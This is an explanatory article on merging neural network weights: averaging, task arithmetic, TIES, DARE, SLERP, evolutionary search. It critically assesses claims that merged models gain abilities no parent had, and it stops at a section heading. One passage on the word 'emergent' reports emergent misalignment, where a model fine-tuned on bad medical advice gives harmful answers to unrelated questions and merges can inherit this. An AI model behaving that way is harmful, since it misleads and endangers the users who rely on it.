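# Behaviors in merged neural networks that none of the parent models exhibited

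## How trained neural networks are merged

Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained neural networks into one network, usually without further training. The merged network is the size of a single model and takes the same compute to run, whereas an ensemble keeps all the models, runs each of them and combines their answers. A merged network often behaves roughly as its parents did. Sometimes, though, it solves problems that every parent failed, fails at tasks that every parent handled, or takes on a manner or a readiness to refuse requests that nobody had seen in the parents.

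### Weights, base models and task vectors

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Large language models have billions of weights. Training adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of data. Training from scratch is expensive, so most developers start with a base model that someone has already trained on a very large, general collection of text or images. They then fine-tune it, which means training it a little more for one purpose, such as mathematics or medical questions. The networks combined in a merge are called its parents, and they are usually different fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

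If θ₀ is the list of all the base model's weights and θ₁ is the same list in a parent, the parent's task vector is the difference, τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀. It records how far and in which direction fine-tuning moved each weight. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that these changes are small, usually within 0.002.

Many developers freeze the base model and train only an adapter. In LoRA, a common form, the adapter for a weight matrix W consists of two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. BA is a low-rank task vector, and developers can merge it like any other. However, averaging the B's and the A's separately gives a different result from averaging the products, because it introduces cross terms such as B₁A₂, which neither parent contained.

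### The merge operations

The simplest merge is a weighted average of n parents with the same architecture, weight by weight:

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ, where the α's sum to 1.

Task arithmetic adds task vectors to the base instead:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ.

Each λ is a merge coefficient. As *ACLArena* (2026) notes, coefficients that sum to 1 give the weighted average, because the base cancels out. If they sum to less than 1, some of the base remains. If they sum to more than 1, the base has a negative weight, and the merged network can lie outside the region that the base and the parents span.

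Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* and tested it on eight image-classification tasks. Adding two task vectors gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialists. With all eight, the best model kept 91.2%. They also found that task vectors for different tasks are close to orthogonal, meaning that moving along one barely moves the model along another, which probably explains why so little accuracy is lost. Coefficients can also be negative. The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and then subtracted that task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little harm to general language modeling. So a task vector can carry a behavioral tendency as well as a skill.

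Trouble starts when two parents move the same weight in opposite directions. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found such sign conflicts even between two parents, and more of them as the number of parents grew. Their method, TIES, has three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep only the largest changes and set the rest to zero. Across eleven fine-tuned models, keeping the top 20% cost almost no performance.
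2. Elect signs. For each weight, add up the changes that survived and take the sign of the total.
3. Average what agrees. Take the mean of only those changes that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros, then multiply by a coefficient λ and add the result to the base.

A toy network with three weights, each 1.0 in the base model, shows the difference. In this example, trimming keeps the two largest changes in each task vector.

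| Change to the base | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector of parent A | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Task vector of parent B | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Task arithmetic, both λ = 0.5 (plain average) | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.25 |
| Task arithmetic, both λ = 1 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| A after trimming | 0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| B after trimming | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + |
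| TIES, λ = 1 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 |

The parents conflict in weight 2. Averaging changes it by +0.1, which is a sixth of A's change and in the opposite direction to B's. TIES keeps all of A's change and discards B's, which is good for A's task and may or may not hurt B's. The merged weights under TIES are 1.5, 1.6 and 1.4. The first comes from B and the other two from A, a combination that no weighted average of the two parents would give. Task arithmetic with both coefficients at 1 gives a first weight of 1.6, which is higher than either parent's (1.1 in A and 1.5 in B).

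DARE, the method that Yu and colleagues proposed, thins the task vectors at random before merging. It sets each change δ to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p. The expected value of each change is then

p · 0 + (1 − p) · δ/(1 − p) = δ,

so each linear layer gives, on average over the random draws, the output it gave before. With p = 0.5, A's task vector might become (0, 1.2, 0). Yu and colleagues could drop 90% and sometimes 99% of the changes without much loss, while dropping 30 or 40% without the rescaling made results noticeably worse. Thin vectors collide less often when one adds them up. The price is noise: the variance of each rescaled change is δ²p/(1 − p), nine times δ² at p = 0.9. That is harmless while the changes are tiny and a great many of them contribute to each output. After continued pre-training, a longer and heavier kind of further training, changes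 reach about 0.03, and DARE stops working.

SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, merges two parents along an arc instead of a straight line:

θ = [sin((1 − t)Ω)/sin Ω] · θ₁ + [sin(tΩ)/sin Ω] · θ₂,

where Ω is the angle between the two lists of weights and t runs from 0 to 1. The usual argument for it, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, repeat, is that a straight average of two vectors pointing in different directions comes out shorter than they are, while the arc preserves length. But when Ω is small, as it is for two parents that have barely left a shared base, the two fractions approach 1 − t and t, and SLERP becomes the plain average.

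Another approach keeps the weights unchanged and combines layers from different models in a new order. For example, the first layers of one model can be followed by a block of layers from another to form a deeper network. Hobbyists call this "FrankenMerging" and used it to make the popular Goliath-120b. For any of these methods, evolutionary merging finds the coefficients or the layer order by repeatedly trying, scoring and selecting candidates.

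The choice of merging method matters a good deal. In *Arcee's MergeKit*, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) merged a medical model, Meditron-7B, with the chat version of Llama 2 in four ways. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the linear merge scored 48.4, SLERP 48.0, TIES 45.0 and DARE combined with TIES 41.2. These results come from one pair of parents, so they don't establish a general ranking of the methods. The near tie between the linear merge and SLERP is expected from the formula, and DARE's low score fits its known weakness with models that have undergone continued pre-training, as Meditron had.

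### Why averaging works at all

Averaging the weights of two good networks does not necessarily produce a good network. To check, researchers measure the loss at points along the straight line between the two sets of weights, θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the mean of the losses at its two ends (some researchers subtract the larger of the two instead). Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero.

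In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested when this connection arises. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, copied it, finished training both copies on the same data in different random orders, and then tested networks with weights on the straight line between the two. When they made the copies before any training, the networks in the middle of the line did no better than random guessing, except with the smallest classifier. Accuracy no longer dropped along the line when they made the copies later, after 3% of training for the small ResNet-20 and 20% for the larger ResNet-50.

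Fine-tuning from a base is the extreme case of late copying. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found no barrier between two fine-tunings of one pre-trained image model. They found clear barriers between two networks trained from random weights, even when both runs started from the same weights. So sharing initial random weights is generally not enough. The parents must also share enough training to settle which region of low loss they will end up in.

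Fine-tuned models merge better than models trained from scratch partly because their weights are closer together. Song and Zheng give a standard bound showing that if the curvature of the loss never exceeds L, the loss at the midpoint exceeds the mean of the parents' losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖². On a set of clip-art images, Neyshabur and colleagues measured a distance of 178 between two fine-tuned models and 822 between two trained from scratch, which makes the bound about 21 times looser for the second pair if L is the same. On chest X-rays, however, the two distances were 200 and 255, so distance is unlikely to be the full explanation.

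The order of the hidden units also affects whether averaging works. Shuffling the units within a layer, and their connections to match, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. Two unrelated networks may have learned similar features but stored them in different places, in which case averaging mixes unrelated features. Networks fine-tuned from the same base model inherit its order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reordered the units of one network to match another before averaging, which removed the loss barrier between two independently trained image classifiers.

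Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, allow more such rearrangements, and reordering alone is not enough to align them. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, measured a barrier of 4.60 between two independently trained one-billion-parameter language models. In the usual logarithmic units, a barrier that high cuts the probability the network gives to the right next token about a hundredfold. Matching the weights without regard to the loss left the barrier at 4.75. Learning the alignment of both models by gradient descent on the loss lowered it to 0.23, although a pair of seven-billion-parameter models called OLMo kept a much higher barrier. Merging unrelated language models is therefore no longer hopeless, but it requires data and optimization, and almost all merging still uses related models.

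The barrier is calculated from average loss on one set of test data, so a low barrier doesn't show how the averaged network behaves on inputs that are missing from that data or too rare to affect the average much.

### Federated averaging

Federated averaging applies the same weighted average, again and again, to copies of one model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed it at Google for phones, whose data should stay on the phone. In each round a server sends the current weights w to a random selection of m devices. Each device trains its copy on its own data and returns the new weights, and the server computes

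w(new) = (n₁/n)w₁ + (n₂/n)w₂ + … + (nₘ/n)wₘ,

where nₖ is the number of training examples on device k and n is their total. The fractions sum to 1, so w(new) also equals w plus the sum of the terms (nₖ/n)(wₖ − w). That is task arithmetic, with w as the base, wₖ − w as a task vector and nₖ/n as its merge coefficient. The only addition is that the result goes out again as the base of the next round. Re-synchronization, the recombining of separately trained copies of a model into one set of weights, is thus an old and ordinary operation.

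If each device takes a single gradient step on all its data, the average of their weights exactly matches the result of one step on the pooled data, because the weighted mean of the gradients is the gradient of the pooled loss. This equality fails with more local steps because each copy computes its later steps from weights that the other copies do not have. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), explains task arithmetic similarly, treating task vectors as approximate gradients. On this view, merging approximates joint training with less computation, and the approximation gets worse the longer the parents have trained separately.

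McMahan and colleagues warned that averaging could in principle produce an arbitrarily bad model. To test this, they trained two small networks on separate sets of 600 images of handwritten digits. The average was bad when the networks had different random starts, but when they shared one, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either parent. This result may be consistent with the later finding that a shared random start is not generally enough, because the one network for which Frankle and colleagues found it sufficient was also a small digit classifier.

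### Who merges models, and why

Merging appeals to hobbyists because it costs little. MergeKit, an open-source tool by Goddard and colleagues, loads only the weights it needs at each moment, so it runs on a laptop without a graphics processor. By 2024 people had used it for thousands of merges, without access to the parent models' training data.

Laboratories merge models at several stages of development. At the end of pre-training, they average checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during a single run. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) examines several ways of weighting them. The base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, taken about 1.6 billion tokens apart, and it outperformed each of them. *MergeMix* (2026) describes a final model made by averaging sixteen checkpoints. It also describes merging specialist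 models in different proportions to find out which mixture of training data would work best, an approach that relies on a merged model resembling one trained on the mixture.

After pre-training, developers usually merge models because different kinds of training interfere with each other. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes an effort to build one company model that was good at following instructions, calling software functions and general work. Training on several rewards at once made the model worse at following instructions, so the developers did three reinforcement-learning runs from one checkpoint and combined the results with SLERP. Merging can also restore an ability that fine-tuning has damaged. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) introduced an open three-billion-parameter model. According to Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning tools, its developers merged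 the fine-tuned weights with an earlier checkpoint to keep the model's ability to handle long texts.

Cohere built its commercial model Command A by linear merging of expert models. *Command A* (2025) reports that SLERP and task vectors brought no significant gain. Raising an expert's coefficient usually improved the merged model in that expert's domain, but the losses in other domains were much harder to predict, so the team searched for coefficients by trial. They raised the coefficients of experts in whatever domain a candidate model lagged, then varied all the coefficients around those of the current candidate.

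## What counts as a behavior that no parent had

People mean different things when they say a merged network has gained something its parents lacked. They may mean that it scores higher on a test than its best parent, that it correctly answers a particular question every parent got wrong, or that it acts in a way no parent does, for example by flattering users or refusing harmless requests. This makes a gain harder to identify than a loss. Cohere's team could see from test scores when a candidate for Command A had become worse in some domain.

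### Higher scores, new answers and new conduct

A merged model can outscore both parents without giving a new correct answer, and it can give one without outscoring them. Suppose a test has twelve questions. Parent A gets questions 1 to 6 right and parent B gets questions 5 to 10 right, so each scores 6 and both miss questions 11 and 12. A merged model that gets questions 1 to 9 right beats each parent by three points, but at least one parent got each of those questions right. A merged model that gets only questions 1 to 4 and question 11 right scores lower than either parent, but its correct answer to question 11 is new.

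Most claims about successful merges concern scores. A well-known merge of a Japanese language model with mathematics models, for example, outscored all its parents on mathematics problems in Japanese. *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025), a study of merging for finance, gives a good example of a new answer. One question required a calculation from figures in a financial document. The finance parent picked out a wrong value for 2017, $42, and arrived at $5. The mathematics parent reasoned about unrelated entities. The merged model found both values and did the arithmetic correctly. The researchers think it combined the first parent's reading of documents with the second's reasoning, which is plausible. But they chose this single question as an illustration, and they pair it with the next question in the test, where the merge failed.

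New conduct is the hardest to establish, because there are no correct answers to score against and whether the parents appear to lack it depends on how much they were tested. If a parent never does something in 300 test prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 1% (the usual 95% upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of prompts). A merged model that does it once in 200 prompts may therefore be showing a behavior the parent already had.

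A merged model's odd behavior can also be easy to trace to an ancestor. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) evolved populations of merged models. When they asked for an analogy in a creative writing task, one merge wrote it as a Python function, probably because a coding model was among its ancestors. They also had to filter out merges that wrote gibberish. The gibberish is a better example of new behavior, since the parents were all working models.

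Whether a behavior counts as new also depends on whether the merge is compared with the base model. Fine-tuning can make the parents lose answers that the base model gave, and a merge may recover them simply because its weights are closer to the base. For example, the average of two equally long task vectors (fine-tuned weights minus base weights) at right angles is only about 71% as long as either of them. A recovered answer is new compared with the parents, but it doesn't show an ability that the base model lacked.

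### The word "emergent"

Researchers often call a new answer or behavior in a merged model "emergent", a word with two other common uses in AI. In one, an ability is emergent if small models lack it and larger models of the same kind have it. Some researchers think some of these abilities are artifacts of how people measure them. For example, if a problem counts as solved only when ten steps in a row are right, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 95% raises the score from 11% to 60%, so a steady improvement looks like a sudden one.

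*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) uses "emergent" in the other sense, for a capability that arises from fine-tuning although nobody trained for it. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with medicine, which is called emergent misalignment. A parent can have an emergent behavior in this sense, so if two parents with emergent misalignment produce a merge that is also misaligned, its misalignment is emergent but not new. The correct answer in the finance study was new to the merge but not emergent in either sense, because neither a larger model nor a side effect of one parent's fine-tuning had produced it.

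A merge can also seem to have a new behavior because of how the behavior is measured. Zhou and Rodolà count an answer as misaligned when a judge model rates it below a cutoff, so a merge could be counted as misaligned when its answers are only slightly worse than its parents'. They raised the cutoff from 20 to 50 and found no significant reversal in their comparisons. Varying the cutoff is easy and would strengthen most claims about new behavior.

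### Why averaging weights need not average behavior

Zhou and Rodolà also describe a common intuition about merging: an average keeps what its inputs share and cannot introduce what none of them contains. As a statement about weights this is close to a truism. As a statement about what a network does, it is false even for a network with two weights,

f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x.

Suppose one parent has weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Both output 0 for every x, because one of the weights multiplying x is zero. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), outputs 0.25x. Their sum, (1, 1), which is what task arithmetic gives with a base of (0, 0) and both coefficients at 1, outputs x. Merging can therefore produce a network that responds to x even when neither parent does, and the strength of that response depends on the merge coefficients.

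Merging can also remove a behavior that both parents had. Parents with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both output x, but their average is (0, 0), which outputs 0. The parents compute the same function with different weights. The same is true of networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units, which Git Re-Basin aligns.

For any two parents (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), a little algebra gives the difference between the output of the averaged network and the average of the parents' outputs:

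−¼ (a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂) x.

If the parents differ in only one of the two weights, this term is zero and the merged network's behavior is the average of the parents' behavior. Otherwise, the result depends on whether the two differences have the same sign. Halving both differences divides the term by four, so with fine-tuning changes of 0.002 or less, a single pair of weights contributes a few millionths at most. A real layer adds up many such terms, which mostly cancel if they are unrelated and accumulate if they are related. The small network therefore proves that new behavior is possible, but doesn't show how common it is in large models.

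A merged model can also give a new answer simply by averaging its parents' scores. A language model usually picks the option it scores highest. Suppose one parent scores options A, B and C at 5, 4 and 0, and the other scores them at 0, 4 and 5. The first picks A and the second picks C. A merge that exactly averages their scores gives the options 2.5, 4 and 2.5, so it picks B. Neither parent gave that answer, but both ranked it second, and an ensemble of the two would also have picked it.

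### Model Swarms and the "impossible" questions

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Swarms*, report some very high rates of new answers. They fine-tuned Gemma-7B, a small language model from Google, on ten kinds of instruction data to get ten experts, and then ran a search through the space of weights:

1. Interpolate between random pairs of experts until there are twenty sets of weights, called particles.
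2. Give each particle a velocity, the direction in which its weights will move. At every step, mix the old velocity with a pull toward the best weights this particle has found, a pull toward the best that any particle has found, and a push away from the worst. The proportions vary at random.
3. Move all the particles and score them on a validation set, usually of 200 questions. Repeat up to 50 times, stopping early if the best score no longer improves.

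The search raised scores. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the best initial expert answered 23.7% of the test questions correctly and the best particle answered 45.9%. Fine-tuning a model directly on the same 200 validation questions gave 27.9%. On MMLU, the score rose from 53.7% to 58.3%. The search did not use the test questions, which makes these gains more credible.

The evidence for new answers is much weaker. Feng and colleagues took the questions that every initial expert got wrong, and asked how many of them at least one expert got right after the search. They call the result correctness emergence, or C-emerge:

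C-emerge = (questions that all experts got wrong before and at least one got right after) / (questions that all experts got wrong before).

It averaged 44.8% across four datasets, ranging from 36.0% to 53.5%. The researchers call these questions previously "impossible" and conclude that the search brought out new skills.

But "at least one" is a very generous standard. Imagine ten models that choose among four options at random. All ten are wrong on a question with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, so out of 1,000 questions about 56 would count as impossible. Let the same ten models guess again. The chance that at least one of them is now right is

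1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%,

and 53 of the 56 impossible questions have been solved, although nothing about the models has changed. With twenty models the figure would be 99.7%.

Real models don't guess independently. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) points out that models trained on overlapping data share blind spots, and when one gives a plausible wrong answer, others often give it too. The particles also converge on one region of the weight space during the search, which presumably makes their answers more alike. Without new skills, then, one should have expected less than 94% from Model Swarms. Setting 1 − 0.75ᵏ equal to the average C-emerge of 0.448 gives k ≈ 2.1, so on four-option questions, about two independent guesses per question would account for the average, and fewer than three for the highest. A pool of ten or more imperfectly correlated models could easily supply that much variety.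 Guessing would explain far less on a test like GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number.

The same kind of check weakens the evidence that Feng and colleagues see for hidden expertise in weak models. Only 10.4% of the particles that ended as the best had also started as the best, and 56.9% had started in the bottom half. If there were ten particles and starting rank had no influence, one would expect 10% and 50%.

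"Impossible" is also too strong a word for the questions that all the initial experts failed. The researchers generated text by greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so each expert had one try at one wording. In a separate experiment, they had another model paraphrase questions in ten slightly different ways and measured how much the answers varied. The variation dropped sharply after the search, which is a real improvement in reliability. It also implies that the initial experts' answers often depended on small details of wording, and that at least one expert would probably have answered some of the failed questions correctly if they had been phrased slightly differently.

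### MERGEvolve's emergent capability rate

*Model Merging to Evolution* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure. Its method, MERGEvolve, starts from a merge of ten fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2b, a model with about two billion weights. In each of ten rounds, it makes ten copies of the model with random noise added to the weights, scores them on the task, and shifts the model's weights toward the noise that helped. The final model is therefore not a pure merge, and the noise can move it to weights that no weighted average of the parents would give.

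The emergent capability rate is the share of questions that the final model gets right, out of those that all the initial experts got wrong. The final model gets one try at each question, so a random guess among n options is right with probability 1/n.

| Test | Answer format | Emergent capability rate | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (school science) | Nearly always four options | 13.95% | about 25% |
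| MMLU (broad knowledge) | Four options | 9.46% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | Up to ten options | 7.81% | about 10% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | Short free-form answer | 6.32% | low |
| MATH (competition problems) | Free-form answer | 2.26% | close to 0 |

On all three multiple-choice tests, the evolved model solved fewer of the questions than random guessing would have. It was more likely repeating the experts' mistakes than guessing, because when all ten experts had chosen the same wrong option, a model built from them would usually choose it too. The model could still have a few new abilities among many inherited errors, but a score below chance is no evidence that it does.

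Uniform guessing is in any case a crude yardstick. A better one is the number of these questions that an eleventh expert of the same kind would get right. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen expert answers a given question correctly, and suppose that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Average accuracy is then 50%, not far from the 52.9% that the best expert scored on MMLU. Among the questions that ten experts failed, an eleventh would succeed on

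∫ p(1 − p)¹⁰ dp / ∫ (1 − p)¹⁰ dp = 1/12 ≈ 8.3%,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Nobody has measured the real spread of p, so the closeness to 9.46% is partly luck. Still, a rate of about this size requires no new ability at all. The evolved model's total score on MMLU was 53.5%, which is about six more correct answers in 1,000 than the best expert gave.

Some of the experts may have known the answers to questions they failed. Two of the methods that Wang and colleagues used for comparison scored 13.6% and 19.5% on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, yet they scored 25.6% and 26.8% on the harder MMLU-Pro. A model that merely lacked knowledge would not score that far below chance. Most likely, these models often gave answers in a form that the grading program did not recognize. If some of the experts did the same, the list of questions they all failed includes some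 that they could answer.

Grading can badly distort such lists. *CO · FAILURE*, a project page about questions that every model in a pool gets wrong, describes an audit of questions that had been graded as universal failures. The audit found no genuine universal failures on MATH-500, GPQA (graduate-level science) and several other tests. Only one question remained, from MMLU-Pro, and the raters judged it ambiguous. Small models like those in MERGEvolve surely do fail many of the same questions, so the audit's result doesn't apply to them directly, but it is a good reason to read the questions before calling them unsolvable.

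Guessing helps less on DROP and MATH, so the results there are more interesting. DROP asks about a passage of text, and the answer is often a small number or a few words from the passage. Wang and colleagues scored it by exact match, so a correct answer with an extra word counted as wrong. Their search used 200 DROP questions and would have favored any change that made answers shorter, so part of the 6.32% may be a change of style. On MATH, the best expert solved 14.3% of the 1,000 test problems, which leaves at most 857 that all the experts failed. A rate of 2.26% is therefore at most 19 problems, and the merged model's success on some of them may be new behavior.

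The comparison also lacks a row for the base model, which may matter more than usual here. The paper lists a scaling coefficient of 0.00001, and the merging formula multiplies every task vector by this coefficient. If the listed value applies to the starting point of the search, that starting point contains less than a millionth of each task vector and is practically identical to the base model. The paper's theoretical part assumes a coefficient equal to the number of experts, so perhaps the listed value applies only to the noise phase. But if the search did begin next to the base model, some of the "emergent" answers could be answers that the base model already gave and the experts had lost.

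### What would show a real gain

The most direct control is to give the parents as many tries as the merged models get. Dai and colleagues came close to this. They evolved pools of merged models and measured coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in a pool gets right. Coverage has the same weakness as C-emerge, but they compared each pool with three or eight answers per question from a single parent, a general instruction-following model. They used a temperature of 0.7, at which the output varies between tries. The table shows the pools' average advantage across the benchmarks, in percentage points.

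| Model family | Three merges against three specialist models, one try each | Three merges against one parent, three tries | Eight merges against one parent, eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | +2.06 | −0.45 | −1.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +4.40 | +0.40 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.21 | +0.49 | +1.54 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | +9.69 | +9.35 | +7.04 |
| Average | +3.99 | +2.45 | +2.04 |

Most of the average advantage over resampling comes from DeepSeek. Without it, the averages in the last two columns fall to 0.15 and 0.37 points, so merging added very little for the three Qwen families beyond what one parent could do with more tries. The DeepSeek result looks like a real exception, although a stricter control would have divided the tries among all the parents. When the researchers reduced each pool to one answer, the average advantage over resampling was about one point.

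Dai and colleagues also show individual questions that a merge solved but the specialist models, a model with 72 billion weights and all eight samples from the general parent did not. On one of these, a physics question from GPQA, most of the failed attempts ran past the limit of 1,024 tokens, which usually meant a mark of zero. The evolutionary search had used a limit of 512, so it had selected for merges that gave brief answers. The merge may therefore have succeeded by being brief, without any new knowledge of physics. The researchers describe the skills they found as "bounded by the initial seed models' capabilities".

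Free-form answers remove most of the benefit of guessing, but a model can still solve a problem by luck. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested many ways of combining models, including debate and voting as well as merging. On average, the combined systems solved 18.5% of the problems that no single model in the pool had solved. Model Swarms solved 28.6% of such problems in programming, where a random answer has almost no chance of being right. The coding test had 114 problems, and the reported percentages fit only if the single models had all failed the same 21 or 42 of them, so Model Swarms solved 6 or 12. These models also answered at a temperature of 0.7. Suppose that three parents and their merge each have a 30% chance of solving any given problem. All three parents fail about a third of the time, and the merge then solves 30% of the problems they failed, even though it is no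 more capable than they are.

A convincing experiment would have to rule all of this out. Researchers could ask every parent and the base model each question fifty times, in several wordings, and keep only the questions that all of them fail every time. A model that fails fifty times in a row probably has less than a 6% chance of success on any one try. If the merged model then answers such a question correctly in twenty of fifty new tries, luck is not a reasonable explanation. For four-option multiple-choice questions, researchers could shuffle the options and require the right answer in four different orders, which random guessing would achieve once in 256 attempts. They should also test an ensemble of the parents, to catch right answers that were merely every parent's second choice.

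The choice of merge coefficients also must not depend on the questions used in the final test. Model Swarms and MERGEvolve both keep separate test questions for their scores, but these come from the same benchmark as the questions that guided the search, so a model can still gain by adapting to the benchmark's format. A different benchmark is a harder test. When Wang and colleagues used MERGEvolve to tune a model on GSM8K, it scored 13.3% on MATH, one percentage point below the best single expert. A model tuned on MMLU scored 27.2% on MMLU-Pro, against 26.6% for the best expert. The comparison is a little unfair to MERGEvolve, since the best expert is picked by its score on the target test, but gains this small are weak evidence of a new general ability.

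## New abilities composed from the parents' separate skills

The strongest case for new abilities in merged models comes from questions that require two skills when each parent has only one. For example, a model that reads Japanese but is poor at arithmetic will fail a mathematics problem written in Japanese, and so will a model that is good at arithmetic but misreads the text. If a merge of the two solves the problem, it has a composed ability that neither parent had.

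Gains on such questions can be large even if the merge is worse at each skill than the better parent. Suppose that an answer is right only if both skills work, and that they fail independently. The chance of success is then the product of the two. With some invented numbers:

| Model | Mathematics works | Japanese works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Japanese parent | 15% | 95% | 14% |
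| Merge | 65% | 80% | 52% |

The merge scores 15 points below the better parent in each skill, but on questions that need both skills it succeeds more than two and a half times as often as either parent. It only has to keep most of each skill to do this, which seems plausible because Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks barely interfere in image classifiers. An ensemble that votes between the parents' answers would not get the same gain, because on most of these questions both parents are wrong.

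### How evolutionary merging works

The best-known attempt to build a composed ability is a Japanese mathematics model that Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*. Their Tokyo company, Sakana AI (2024), released the method in March 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in January 2025. The model's three parents are Shisa Gamma, a Japanese model, and WizardMath and Abel, two English mathematics models. Each has seven billion weights and is based on Mistral-7B.

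The researchers merged them with DARE and TIES together, which left two numbers to set for each parent: its mixing weight, and its density, the share of its changes that survive DARE's thinning. To find good values for these six numbers they used CMA-ES, a standard search method for problems where one can score a setting but can't calculate which way to move it. It works like this:

1. Start with a bell-shaped distribution over the six numbers, centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1/6.
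2. Draw a small batch of settings from the distribution. The batch size is 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ for n numbers, which is nine here.
3. Build the merged model for each setting and let it answer 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese. Its fitness score is the share it gets right.
4. Move the center of the distribution toward the settings that scored best, and stretch it in the directions where good settings lay.
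5. Repeat until 1,000 merges have had their turn, then keep the one with the highest score.

No step involves training, but the search is not free, since 1,000 merges answering 1,069 problems each come to over a million answers.

The problems came from the GSM8K test set, which has 1,319 problems in English. An existing benchmark, MGSM, includes Japanese translations of the first 250, and Akiba and colleagues kept these for the final test. They translated the other 1,069 for the search. They didn't use GSM8K's separate training set, the more natural choice, because the mathematics parents had already trained on it, which made scores on it unreliable.

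They also ran a second kind of search, which keeps the weights fixed and looks for a new path through the parents' layers. Two parents with 32 layers each have 64 layers in total. If a path has 60 steps and each step can use any layer or none, there are 65⁶⁰ possible paths, or about 10¹⁰⁹. To reduce this number, the researchers put all the layers of one parent before all those of the other, lined up three copies of that sequence, and gave each of the resulting 192 positions an on/off switch. That leaves 2¹⁹² paths, about 10⁵⁸, and CMA-ES tried 128 of them in each of 100 rounds.

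A layer in such a path may receive input from a layer it was never connected to before, so the search also set a scaling factor for each jump between layers. When the researchers set all of these factors to 1 in a finished model, its performance fell by more than 20%.

The two searches also work in sequence, with the best weight merge used as a parent in the search over layers. The most successful combination paired the weight merge with the Japanese parent, which gave a network of about ten billion weights.

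### What the Japanese mathematics model could do

An answer counted as correct only if its final number was right and its reasoning was in Japanese. The table gives the results on the 250 test problems and the results of the control experiments.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, the base model | 2.0% |
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 9.6% |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 18.4% |
| Abel (mathematics) | 30.0% |
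| Search over layers, Abel and Shisa Gamma | 36.4% |
| Search over mixing weights, all three parents | 52.0% |
| Both searches | 55.2% |
| Control: TIES without search | 4.4% |
| Control: DARE-TIES without search | 35.2% |
| Control: stacked layers without search | 0.0% |
| Control: best parent after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% |

The jump from 30.0% to 52.0% is far too large to be luck, since the standard error with 250 problems is about three percentage points. The further gain to 55.2% amounts to only eight problems and could easily be luck. The researchers also tried the layer search with every combination of parents and reported the best scores, which slightly inflates its results. The base model scored only 2.0%, so the weight merge can't have succeeded just by moving back toward it.

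The parents' low scores understate their mathematical ability. WizardMath solves 83.2% of GSM8K problems in English, so most of its failures in Japanese come from the language. Akiba and colleagues examined problems that one of their layer merges solved but its mathematics parent did not, and found two main patterns. Sometimes the parent had reasoned correctly but in English, which broke the rule about the answer's language. Other times it had reasoned in Japanese but misunderstood the problem or made a mistake while solving it.

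Only the second pattern involves a wrong solution. In the first, the merge gained only the right output language. The paper gives some further evidence on how much this matters, because its general test of Japanese ability includes the same MGSM problems with different prompts that first show the model some examples. Shisa Gamma scored 29.6% on that version, WizardMath 38.8% and Abel 28.0%. The weight merge scored 50.0% and the merge from both searches 40.0%, so the weight merge's lead over the best parent shrinks from 22 points to 11, and the other merge's lead almost disappears. About half of the weight merge's original gain probably depends on the prompt, but the other half is still a large improvement for a merge.

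### How much of this was the search?

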